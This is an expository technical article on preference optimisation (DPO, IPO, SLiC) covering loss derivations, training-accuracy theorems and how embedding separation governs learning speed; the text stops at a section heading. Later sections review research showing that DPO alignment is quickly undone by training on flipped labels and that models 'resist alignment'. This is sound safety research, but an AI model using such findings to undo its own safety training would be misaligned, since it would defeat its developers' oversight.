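# Training-accuracy guarantees for preference optimisation, and how they depend on how easily preferred behaviours can be told apart

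## What preference optimisation fits, and what a guarantee can promise

Preference optimisation is a family of methods that train a language model on comparisons between answers. A pre-trained model can continue text of every kind, good and bad, and its developers want to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to adjust the model's probabilities. Since 2024, researchers have tried to prove how quickly this training fits its examples and how many of them the model gets right.

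Preference optimisation trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Suppose the prompt is "Can my dog eat chocolate?" One answer warns that chocolate poisons dogs, and the other recommends it as an occasional treat. An annotator picks the warning, so it becomes the preferred answer $y_w$ and the recommendation becomes the rejected answer $y_l$. The model gives each answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

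Annotators disagree, so the theory needs some account of how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer is preferred half the time. The higher-scoring answer is preferred 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 88% when it is 2. If A is preferred to B with log-odds of 1, and B to C with log-odds of 1, then A must be preferred to C with log-odds of exactly 2. Human preferences need not satisfy this constraint.

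### From hidden scores to a loss

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective: maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a frozen starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution,

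$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)/\beta = \log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the reward margin,

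$$m = \beta\,\big(\log\rho_\theta - \log\rho_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's in the trained model, and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the same ratio in the reference model. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ over the pairs.

The trained model normally begins as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at 0 and the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.693. Each pair then contributes to the gradient with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, and 0.88 if the margin falls to −2, so badly ordered pairs count for more. The parameter $\beta$ determines how margins translate into probabilities. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 means that the ratio of preferred to rejected probability has grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. In answers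 of several hundred tokens, small changes at each token can multiply to a factor this large.

### Classifying pairs

DPO is logistic classification once its derivation is set aside, and Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) write it that way in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The input is a prompt with two answers in some order, and the label records which answer was preferred. The predicted probability that the first answer was preferred is $\sigma$ of the score difference, and the sign of that difference gives the predicted label.

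Logistic loss is only one way to train a classifier. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a general convex function $f(m)$ that slopes downward at $m=0$. Ideally, training would directly minimise the number of misordered pairs, but that count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no slope, so a convex function is used instead. Two other methods, like DPO, are special cases of this approach. IPO, introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues), uses a squared loss. SLiC, which *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied to human feedback, uses the hinge loss of support vector machines.

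| Method | Loss as a function of the margin | What happens to a pair as its margin grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | The push weakens but never stops |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | The push stops at 1, and larger margins shrink back |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | The push stops at 1, and larger margins make no difference |

The losses in the table are tidied versions of the originals. IPO's original loss, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) restates, pushes the unscaled difference of log-ratios toward $1/(2\tau)$, and it matches the table's form when $\beta = 2\tau$. The table changes SLiC more. The hinge loss of Zhao and colleagues compares the raw log-probabilities of the two answers without a reference model, and a separate cross-entropy term keeps the model near its starting point. Theorems about "SLiC" in the general family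 concern the version with a reference model.

At the first step of training, every margin is 0, so every pair has the same weight $f'(0)$. The gradient therefore points in the same direction for all three losses and differs only in length. This largely explains why results about early training with DPO tend to carry over to the other two losses, while results about training to convergence do not.

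*Cal-DPO* (2024) says a potential advantage of IPO and SLiC is that they do not require the Bradley–Terry model. The advantage looks modest, because all three methods, as written in the table, compare answers by a difference of scores, so the rule about A, B and C applies to them all. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, we also can no longer interpret the reward that minimises the logistic loss as the annotators' hidden score up to a constant.

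### The yes/no task behind most of the theory

It is hard to prove results about a whole network, so the theory of training accuracy mostly works with a case in which the algebra is easy to follow. A language model turns a prompt $x$ into a vector of $d$ numbers, the final-layer embedding $g(x)$, with $d = 4096$ in models such as Llama. The unembedding matrix has one row of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with $g(x)$ is that token's logit, and softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities.

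*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024), the founding paper of this line of work, combined that picture with Anthropic's persona dataset. For each trait, such as agreeableness or a belief in total utilitarianism, the dataset has 500 statements that fit the trait and 500 that do not. For agreeableness, "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" fits, while a statement professing a liking for confrontations and arguments does not. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement. The preferred answer is "Yes" if the statement fits the trait and "No" if it does not, and the opposite answer is the rejected one.

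Since each answer is a single token, the softmax denominator cancels from the ratio of "Yes" to "No". The updates to the two rows are also exact opposites. If $\Delta w$ is the change in the "Yes" row, the reward margin is

$$m = 2\beta\,\Delta w\cdot g(x)$$

for a fitting statement and the negative of that for the others. So long as training changes only the unembedding matrix and leaves $g$ alone, DPO on this task is exactly logistic regression on the embeddings. It looks for one direction in $d$-dimensional space along which fitting statements score positive and the rest score negative.

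The task is narrow because the two answers are the same two words in every pair, the prompt contains all the information, and annotators never disagree. Im and Li also updated all the parameters of Llama-2-7B in experiments, but their theorems cover the frozen-embedding case.

### Four things a theorem may establish

For now, we call a pair correctly ordered when its reward margin is positive. A theorem may show that the loss falls, that the trained model orders the training pairs correctly, that it orders new pairs correctly, or that it gives better answers. Each of these results does not always imply the next, though readers can easily assume it does.

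The loss can fall while many pairs are still in the wrong order. If four of ten pairs have a margin of +3 and the other six have a margin of −0.1, the average loss is 0.466, well below the starting value of 0.693, but 60% of the pairs are misordered. A low enough loss does guarantee high accuracy, because each misordered pair adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to the total loss. The share of misordered pairs therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy this way requires an average loss of about 0.07 or less.

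A model that orders every training pair correctly may still misorder new pairs, since a model with enough parameters can memorise. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, therefore define the population risk, which is the probability that a fresh pair from the same distribution has a margin of zero or less. Wills and colleagues connect the loss to accuracy on the population through a standard inequality from learning theory. If the population loss exceeds the lowest possible value by $\varepsilon$, accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. For an excess of 0.02, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points. The best possible accuracy may be well under 100%. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, no predictor can agree with them more than 70% of the time.

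A guarantee of accuracy on training pairs does not guarantee better answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and the rejected answer a probability of 0.10 each, and training moves them to 0.05 and 0.01. The margin is positive, and the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But both have become less likely, and a probability of 0.14 has moved to answers that nobody compared. For this reason, Wills and colleagues do not treat accuracy on pairs as proof of better output. Results about the policy, meaning the model as a producer of answers, need further assumptions. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* bounds how far a trained policy falls short of a benchmark policy, and the bound depends on the curvature of the loss and on how well the dataset covers the possible answers. Even that benchmark is weaker than the optimum of online RLHF,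 in which the model gets feedback on new answers it generates during training.

### Two accuracies

"Correctly ordered" can mean two things. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs whose reward margin is positive. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model itself gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) stress this distinction in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, and an example with just four probabilities shows why it matters.

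| | Reference model, preferred / rejected | Trained model, preferred / rejected | Margin at $\beta=0.1$ | Implicit reward | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.06 | +0.07 | right | wrong |
| Pair B | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.03 | −0.07 | wrong | right |

In pair A, training has raised the ratio from a quarter to a half, but the model would still produce the rejected answer twice as often as the preferred one. In pair B, training has lowered the ratio, but it started high enough that the model would still produce the preferred answer more often.

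More training does not always close the gap. Chen and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, perfectly optimising the DPO objective multiplies the reference model's ratio by $\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$. If pair A starts with a ratio of 1/4 and 60% of raters prefer the better answer, the optimal ratio at $\beta = 1$ is 0.375. This is below 1, so the ranking stays wrong however long training continues. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal ratio is about 14, and the ranking is correct. The reward margin at the optimum is positive in both cases.

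Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit-reward accuracy, because users receive answers drawn from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model. However, they do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality. The first thing to check in a theorem is which accuracy it uses. In the persona task, implicit-reward accuracy depends only on the sign of $\Delta w\cdot g(x)$, so the model's initial leaning towards "Yes" or "No" does not affect it. Ranking accuracy depends on the sign of $(w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}} + 2\Delta w)\cdot g(x)$, where $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ are the rows before training, so the update has to overcome any initial leaning towards the wrong answer. The accuracy theorem in Im and Li's 2024 paper counts pairs by ranking, while the population risk in their 2025 paper counts them by reward margin,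 so a percentage from one does not translate directly into a percentage from the other.

### Three senses of "easy to tell apart"

Embedding separation, called "preference distinguishability" in the 2024 paper, is the distance between the mean final-layer embedding of a behaviour's positive examples and that of its negative examples. Preference strength is how far an annotator's probability of preferring one answer is from one half. Response similarity is how alike the two answers in a pair are, in wording or in the model's representation.

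In the persona task, separation in the model's embeddings varies even though preference strength and response similarity do not. Preference strength is always at its maximum because every statement has a fixed right answer, and response similarity is constant, at least in wording, because the answers are always "Yes" and "No". Yet on Llama-3.1-8B, Im and Li measured a separation of 5.090 for the behaviour "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.259 for "willingness to make acausal trades". Separation also depends on the model. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the same two behaviours gave 3.329 and 10.308. A preference on which all annotators agree can therefore be only weakly separated in a particular model's embeddings.

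In the theorems, "distinguishable" preferences are those with high embedding separation, the distance that governs how fast gradient descent fits a behaviour. Pairs of responses can also differ in their wording or in how clearly annotators prefer one of them, and these differences don't always go together. "The dose is 5 mg" and "The dose is 50 mg" share nearly all their wording, but every competent annotator would prefer the correct one. Two poems on the same subject may have hardly a word in common and still divide annotators evenly.

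## Why well-separated examples are learned faster

In the yes/no task, a short calculation links embedding separation to learning speed. Take one behaviour with $n$ statements, half of which fit the trait. Train only the unembedding matrix, by gradient descent on all the statements at once, with learning rate $\eta$. At each step, every statement adds a multiple of its own embedding to the "Yes" row. The multiple is $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)/n$, with a plus sign if the statement fits and a minus sign if it does not. Before training, every margin is 0 and every $\sigma(-m)$ is one half, so the first update is

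$$\Delta w(1) = \frac{\eta\beta}{2n}\Big(\sum_{\text{fitting}} g(x) - \sum_{\text{not fitting}} g(x)\Big) = \frac{\eta\beta}{4}\,b, \qquad b = \hat\mu_+ - \hat\mu_-.$$

Here $\hat\mu_+$ and $\hat\mu_-$ are the mean embeddings of the fitting and the non-fitting statements, and the length of $b$ is the embedding separation. The first update therefore points from the mean of one group to the mean of the other.

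To see what this does to the margins, put the update into $m = 2\beta\,\Delta w\cdot g(x)$. A fitting statement gets a margin of $\frac{\beta^2\eta}{2}\,b\cdot g(x)$ and a non-fitting one gets the negative of that. The average over all $n$ statements is

$$\bar m(1) = \frac{\beta^2\eta}{4}\,\|b\|^2 .$$

The average margin grows with the square of the separation because separation enters this formula twice. A longer $b$ makes the update longer, and it also means that the two groups lie further apart along the direction of the update. Im and Li reach the same expression in their appendix but call it the average improvement in the logits. Strictly, the logits improve by $\frac{\beta\eta}{4}\|b\|^2$, and multiplying this by another $\beta$ gives the reward margin.

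The two behaviours measured on Llama-3.1-8B had separations of 5.09 and 18.26. The average margin after one step is proportional to the square of the separation (about 25.9 and 333.4), so it is about 13 times as large for the better-separated behaviour, although that behaviour's update is only 3.6 times as long. The ratio of the margins does not depend on $\beta$ or the learning rate.

### Single pairs and later steps

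Some pairs can be in the wrong order even when the average margin is positive. Let $b$ be the mean of the fitting statements minus the mean of the non-fitting ones, and let $c$ be the midpoint between the two means. A fitting statement at its group's mean has a margin proportional to $\tfrac12\|b\|^2 + b\cdot c$, and a non-fitting one has a margin proportional to $\tfrac12\|b\|^2 - b\cdot c$. The term $b\cdot c$ cancels in the average, but if it is large, it can give one whole group negative margins. It equals half the difference between the squared lengths of the two means, so it is zero only when they are equally long.

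On Llama-3.1-8B, a small difference between the lengths of the two groups' means can cancel one group's gain from the first step. Across the persona dataset, Im and Li found an average embedding length of 139.6 and an average cosine similarity of 0.956 between an embedding and its group's mean, so the means have a length of about 133. A difference of 0.1 is enough to cancel the gain at a separation of 5.09, but it takes about 1.25 at a separation of 18.26. A well-separated behaviour therefore gains more on average and also tolerates more imbalance between its two groups.

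For later steps we need to follow each margin separately. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, do this in continuous time, for $N$ pairs with single-token answers:

$$\tau\,\frac{dm_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\;s_{ij}\;g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j).$$

A larger constant $\tau$ makes training slower. The factor $s_{ij}$ is 2 if pairs $i$ and $j have the same preferred and rejected answers, −2 if those answers are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no answer in common. Pairs with similar embeddings therefore raise each other's margins if their answers match and lower them if their answers are swapped. When a behaviour is poorly separated, pairs with opposite answers have nearly the same embeddings, so most of these increases and decreases cancel.

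In one idealised case the equation has an exact solution. Suppose all fitting statements share one embedding, all the others share a second, and the two are equally long. Then every pair has the same margin $m$, and after $t$ small steps

$$m + e^{m} = 1 + \tfrac12\,\beta^2\|b\|^2\,\eta t .$$

The table uses this formula with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.0008.

| Steps | Separation 5.09: margin / loss | Separation 18.26: margin / loss |
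|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 / 0.693 | 0.0007 / 0.693 |
| 6,300 | 0.30 / 0.554 | 2.00 / 0.127 |
| 81,000 | 2.00 / 0.127 | 4.65 / 0.010 |

The ratio between the margins shrinks from 13 to below 7 and then to 2.3, because the updates for the better-fitted behaviour keep getting smaller. But the less separated behaviour still takes about 13 times as many steps to reach any given margin. Real embeddings are scattered around their means, so the rule holds only roughly. The step counts are also far higher than in practice, where developers use faster optimisers and train more than the last layer.

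### Theorem 4.1: a limit on how far the weights move

The first-step calculation uses the sample means of one particular dataset. Theorem 4.1 in Im and Li's learning-dynamics paper instead treats the statements as random draws and follows the weights over many steps. It has four groups of assumptions:

- The fitting and the non-fitting embeddings each come from an $\alpha$-subexponential distribution, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. A random variable $X$ is $\alpha$-subexponential if $\mathbb{E}\exp\big((|X|/s)^\alpha\big)\le 2$ for some finite $s$, which limits how often extreme values occur. Normal distributions satisfy this with $\alpha=2$, and smaller values of $\alpha$ allow heavier tails. For vectors, the coordinates must also be independent once the embedding has been centred and rescaled to unit variance.
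- The means $\mu_\pm$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_\pm$ are bounded. The largest variance in any direction is at most $c_v\sqrt d$, and $\|\mu_\pm\| + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\pm)^{1/2}$ is at most $c_n\sqrt d$.
- The DPO parameter shrinks with the width of the model, $\beta = \beta'/\sqrt d$, and the learning rate satisfies $\beta'^2\eta c_n^2\le\tfrac14$, which keeps any single step from moving the margins far.
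- The separation, written as $\|\mu_+-\mu_-\| = d^{\Delta}$, has $\Delta\le\tfrac12$. For $d=4096$ it can be at most 64.

Under these conditions, after $t$ steps of gradient descent,

$$\|W_U(t)-W_U(0)\| \;\le\; 6\,\beta'\eta\, t\, d^{\Delta-1/2},$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The bound holds with probability at least $1-2n\exp(-c'd^{\alpha/4})-4\exp\!\big(-\gamma d^{\alpha\Delta}/4c_v\big)$, with $\gamma=n/\sqrt d$ and an unspecified positive constant $c'$.

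The right-hand side of the bound simplifies to $6\beta\eta t$ times the separation, because $\beta'd^{-1/2}=\beta$ and $d^\Delta$ is the separation. By the first-step calculation, the matrix moves by $\frac{\sqrt2}{4}\beta\eta$ times the separation in one step, so the bound for that step is about 17 times the actual movement.

Im and Li report that the conditions on the mean and covariance hold for Llama-2-7B with small constants. Their later measurements on Llama-3.1-8B support a similar conclusion. The means have length about 133 and embeddings typically lie about 41 from their mean, so $c_n$ needs to be about 2.7. The learning rate in the table above was chosen to satisfy the theorem's limit at that value. The theorem's probability is harder to judge. With 1,000 statements and $d=4096$, the first error term falls below 1 only if $c'$ exceeds 0.12 for $\alpha=2$, or 0.95 for $\alpha=1$.

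Im and Li interpret the theorem to mean that more distinguishable behaviours allow the weights to change faster. But the theorem only gives an upper bound on that change, which does not prove faster learning. If one behaviour's weights can move by at most 5 units and another's by at most 18, the second may still move less than the first. Even a proof that they moved further would not show that they moved in a useful direction, since weights can move far without improving any margin.

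### The lower bound and what it requires

The appendix supplies the missing half in the course of proving Theorem 4.2, which concerns the direction of the decision boundary. For the "Yes" row,

$$\|\Delta w(t)\| \;\ge\; \frac{\beta'\eta t}{16}\,d^{\Delta-1/2} \;=\; \frac{\beta\eta t}{16}\,\|\mu_+-\mu_-\| .$$

The same proof shows that each update has a cosine similarity of at least $1-13d^{-v}$ with $\mu_+-\mu_-$, where a larger $v$ means tighter clusters. For $d=4096$ and the smallest $v$ that the theorem allows, this bound is only about 0.19, so the proof guarantees some movement in the useful direction but not close alignment with it. Together, the upper and lower bounds show that the weights move at a rate proportional to the separation, up to a constant factor.

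The proof of Theorem 4.1 limits the movement of the "Yes" row to $3\beta\eta t$ times the separation, which is 48 times the lower bound. These two inequalities can therefore prove that one behaviour's weights move further than another's only if its separation is at least 48 times as large. The separations here are 5.09 and 18.26, a ratio of 3.6, so the exact first-step formula is better evidence for the order of these two behaviours than the theorems are.

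The lower bound also needs much tighter clusters. The largest variance in any direction may be at most $c_v d^{1/2-2v}$, where $v$ is at least $4\log 2/\log d$ and at most $\tfrac12-\Delta$. For $d=4096$, the smallest permitted $v$ is one third, and the variance limit becomes $c_v/4$, compared with $64c_v$ in Theorem 4.1. The two limits on $v$ also cap the separation at $\sqrt d/16$, which is 4 here. Both measured separations on Llama-3.1-8B exceed this cap. Dividing all embeddings by a large enough constant and multiplying the unembedding matrix by the same constant would bring them under it without changing the model's outputs. But this rescaling also changes the other constants, so the remaining conditions may not hold.

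The proofs of both bounds also rely on a tail bound to show that the sample means are close to the true means. This tail bound is valid for one direction chosen in advance, but the proofs apply it to the direction of the sampling error, which depends on the sample. In thousands of dimensions, small errors in every direction add up to a larger total than this step allows for. With the Llama-3.1-8B measurements and 500 statements per group, the typical error in each mean is about 1.8. Theorem 4.1 only needs this error to be smaller than the separation, and it is for both behaviours. The lower bound needs it to be below a sixteenth of the separation, which is about 0.3 for one behaviour and 1.1 for the other. 1,000 statements in total are too few for that, and the less separated behaviour would need more than 30,000.

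The lower bound covers only the beginning of training. The number of steps must not exceed $d^{1/2-\Delta-v}/(72\beta'^2\eta c_n')$, where $c_n'=c_nd^{1/2-\Delta}$ and $c_n$ is now at most 1. At $d=4096$, with the largest separation and embeddings that the conditions permit, the average margin at the end of this window is about one millionth. The bound therefore confirms the first-step analysis but extends it only slightly, and experiments are needed to show what happens over a full epoch.

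### Five behaviours on two models

In their 2024 paper, Im and Li trained a separate model on each of five behaviours from the persona dataset. From least to most separated on Llama-2-7B, the behaviours are a belief in average utilitarianism, a willingness to build an AI with other goals if that helps with a task, a tendency to keep more options open, a wish to keep one's memory from being wiped, and adherence to Buddhism.

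In the first experiment, only the unembedding matrix of Llama-2-7B was updated, by stochastic gradient descent, which is the case the theory covers. The training loss fell quickly for the well-separated behaviours and slowly for the others. The weights' distance from their starting values grew roughly linearly with the number of steps, and it grew faster for better-separated behaviours, as the two bounds would suggest.

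Next they updated all the parameters for one epoch, using AdamW with $\beta=0.01$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The loss again fell faster for better-separated behaviours, on both the training set and held-out statements. The same happened with $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.1 and 1, though at $\beta=1$ the loss oscillated so much that they cut the learning rate to $10^{-6}$. Full fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, with $\beta=0.01$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, gave similar curves.

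The agreement under full fine-tuning is encouraging, but the quadratic rule does not apply there. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size, so on the first step every coordinate moves by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If we apply this to the unembedding matrix alone, the average margin after one step is $\beta\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of $b$'s coordinates. For difference vectors of similar shape, this margin grows in proportion to the separation, not its square. The factor of 13 in the earlier example would shrink to about 3.6. From the theory, we still expect the same order of behaviours, but with smaller gaps between them.

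The experiments are also correlational, because none of them varied a behaviour's separation while holding everything else fixed. "Subscribes to Buddhism" differs from "subscribes to average utilitarianism" in subject, in how often the topic appears in pre-training text, and probably in how tightly its statements cluster. Any of these differences could affect the loss curve. A cleaner test would take one behaviour, select subsets of its statements with different separations, and compare how fast the model learns each subset.

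Both models date from 2023. In their 2025 paper, Im and Li used Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Llama-3.2-3B, but they measured test accuracy when some labels are wrong rather than learning speed. We can still apply the first-step formula to the separations they report. Instruction tuning raised the separation of "desire to remove safety precautions" from 5.09 to 7.21, and that of "willingness to make acausal trades" from 18.26 to 19.46. The instruction-tuned model should therefore initially learn the first behaviour about twice as fast as the base model, and the second only about 14% faster. Testing this with loss curves would be more informative than showing again that well-separated behaviours are learned first.

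### Training changes the separation

The embeddings have so far been treated as fixed inputs, but full fine-tuning changes them. Im and Li compared them before and after DPO and found that the embeddings of fitting and non-fitting statements generally ended up further apart and more concentrated, with less variance relative to their separation. The fall in this ratio is more reliable evidence than their two-dimensional UMAP maps, because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the gaps in the maps are not reliable measures of separation. The change appeared on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and also at other values of $\beta$ for the one behaviour on which they tested those values.

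The theorems do not cover this change, but the DPO gradient probably causes it. The model's log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are $(w_{\text{Yes}}-w_{\text{No}})\cdot g(x)$. If each embedding could move freely, the gradient would push the embeddings of fitting statements along $w_{\text{Yes}}-w_{\text{No}}$ and the rest in the opposite direction, so the two means would move apart along that line. The separation grows from the start if $b$ already points in roughly the same direction as $w_{\text{Yes}}-w_{\text{No}}$. If the model initially favours the wrong answers, the means may first have to move past each other.

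Other evidence casts doubt on how general the effect is. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports results from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, across three models and six alignment methods. On Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, DPO made preferences less linearly separable than they were in the starting model. The paper suggests that DPO interfered with a preference structure that instruction tuning had already built. This may be compatible with Im and Li's finding, because linear separability depends on the spread of the embeddings as well as the distance between means, and Im and Li started from models without much prior preference training. Still, developers often apply DPO to instruction-tuned models, and the result makes it unsafe to assume that DPO widens separation in them.

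### Learning the opposite labels

If DPO widens the separation, it should also help the model learn faster from further training along the same direction, including training that reverses the first round. Flipping every label replaces $b$ with $-b$, which has the same length. In the frozen-embedding theory, a model therefore learns flipped labels exactly as fast as the original ones, and any training that has increased the separation speeds up learning of both.

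Im and Li tested this prediction for flipped labels by training a base model and a DPO-trained model on labels opposite to the ones used for alignment. The loss fell markedly faster for the DPO-trained model. This held for both a weakly and a strongly separated behaviour, and on both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They saw the same result on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, where the answers are full texts rather than single words. On this dataset, the DPO-trained model's gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers returned to near the base model's level early in the reversed training.

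DPO normally uses each run's starting model as the reference, so the loss measures movement from that starting point. A faster-falling loss therefore does not mean that the aligned model becomes worse than the base model. The aligned model starts out better aligned and has to lose that advantage before it is level with the base model. The HH-RLHF result shows that this can happen quickly. This is evidence that alignment of this kind is easy to undo, but it does not show that aligned models are easier to push to harmful extremes.

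The choice of reference model could by itself cause a difference in training speed. If both runs used the base model as the reference, the aligned model would start with negative margins on the flipped labels. Its pairs would then have weights $\sigma(-m)$ above one half, up to twice the base model's, so its training would start faster even if the separation had not changed.

### Elasticity as a rival explanation

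Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain quick reversal without reference to embeddings. They argue that a model's behaviour is "elastic", meaning that it resists being moved away from what pre-training taught it and rebounds after alignment when further training disturbs it. They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. A model of limited size must share its capacity among the datasets it learns. When a small new dataset takes some of that capacity, their theorem implies that compression of each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, alignment degrades on the order of 10,000 times as fast as pre-trained behaviour.

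The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires each dataset to follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. It also assumes that the model is trained jointly on all the datasets, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last and usually uses only the new data. A few hundred steps of gradient descent might not produce the same result as optimally compressing all the data.

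Their experiments are more directly relevant, though they use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate single answers, rather than DPO. To test resistance, they saved three successive checkpoints from one fine-tuning run and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forwards) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backwards). Across three datasets, three Llama models and three pairs of checkpoints, training backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. However, the two directions use different target texts, so the lower loss may partly reflect that the earlier checkpoints' answers are easier to predict, whatever the model's history.

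To study rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of desirable data and then on a little undesirable data. The models with more desirable training started out better and deteriorated faster, but the decline later levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea from whole datasets to individual training samples.

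Wider separation and elasticity could each explain why aligned models learn flipped labels quickly. Training an aligned model on its original labels again, with a fresh reference model, would help distinguish them. If wider separation is the cause, the model should at first learn the original labels about as fast as the flipped ones, and faster than the base model does. If elasticity is the cause, only the flipped labels should be easy to learn, because only they lead back towards pre-training. The 27 comparisons tend to support the second pattern, subject to the reservation about their target texts. Im and Li's experiment doesn't include this run, but adding it would take little effort and would help show how much of the effect separation explains.

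## The guarantee on training accuracy and how much it promises

A model can learn quickly and still answer incorrectly. In the abstract of their ICML 2024 paper on learning dynamics, Im and Li also claim "rigorous guarantees on the training accuracy". On their conference poster, they summarise the result by saying that sufficient distinguishability allows for learning guarantees. How useful the guarantees are depends on the constants in Theorems 4.2 and 4.3.

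Both concern the yes/no task with frozen embeddings and a single behaviour. After $t$ steps, the model ranks "Yes" above "No" when $B(t)\cdot g(x)$ is positive, where

$$B(t) = w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}} + 2\Delta w(t).$$

The vector $B(t)$ is perpendicular to the decision boundary, a flat surface through the origin with the "Yes" statements on one side and the "No" statements on the other. A sensible direction for $B(t)$ is the difference of the means, $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Theorem 4.2 is about how far $B(t)$ turns towards this direction, and Theorem 4.3 uses that result to give a minimum accuracy.

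### The two theorems

Let $\phi$ be the cosine similarity between the starting vector $B(0)$ and $\mu_+-\mu_-$. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The conditions are those of the lower bound on weight change: tight clusters, controlled by $v$, and embeddings of limited size, with $c_n\le 1$. The constant $c_n' = c_nd^{1/2-\Delta}$ measures the size of the embeddings relative to the separation. Theorem 4.2 then gives

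$$\cos\big(B(t),\,\mu_+-\mu_-\big)\;\ge\;\phi+\frac{(1-13d^{-v}-\phi)\,\beta'\eta t\,d^{\Delta-1/2}}{8\|B(0)\|+\frac{1}{24\beta'c_n'}} \qquad\text{for}\quad t\le T=\frac{d^{1/2-\Delta-v}}{72\,\beta'^2\eta c_n'},$$

with the same probability as in Theorem 4.1. In words, the boundary turns towards the difference of the means at least at a steady rate, for a limited number of steps.

For Theorem 4.3, let $h$ be how far a statement's embedding lies on its correct side, measured along $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Im and Li call this the margin, but it is a distance in embedding space and has nothing to do with the reward margin. The theorem adds the assumptions that $\phi\ge 0$ and $d^{-v}<(1-\phi)/13$. If at least $p$% of the statements satisfy

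$$h\;\ge\;\frac{2c_n'\,d^{\Delta+v}\,\big(576\,\beta'c_n'\|B(0)\|+3\big)}{3\phi d^{v}+(1-13d^{-v}-\phi)},$$

then after $T$ steps the model classifies at least $p$% of them correctly. This is ranking accuracy, whereas the later guarantee that Im and Li proved for many concepts at once counts positive reward margins.

### How the proof works

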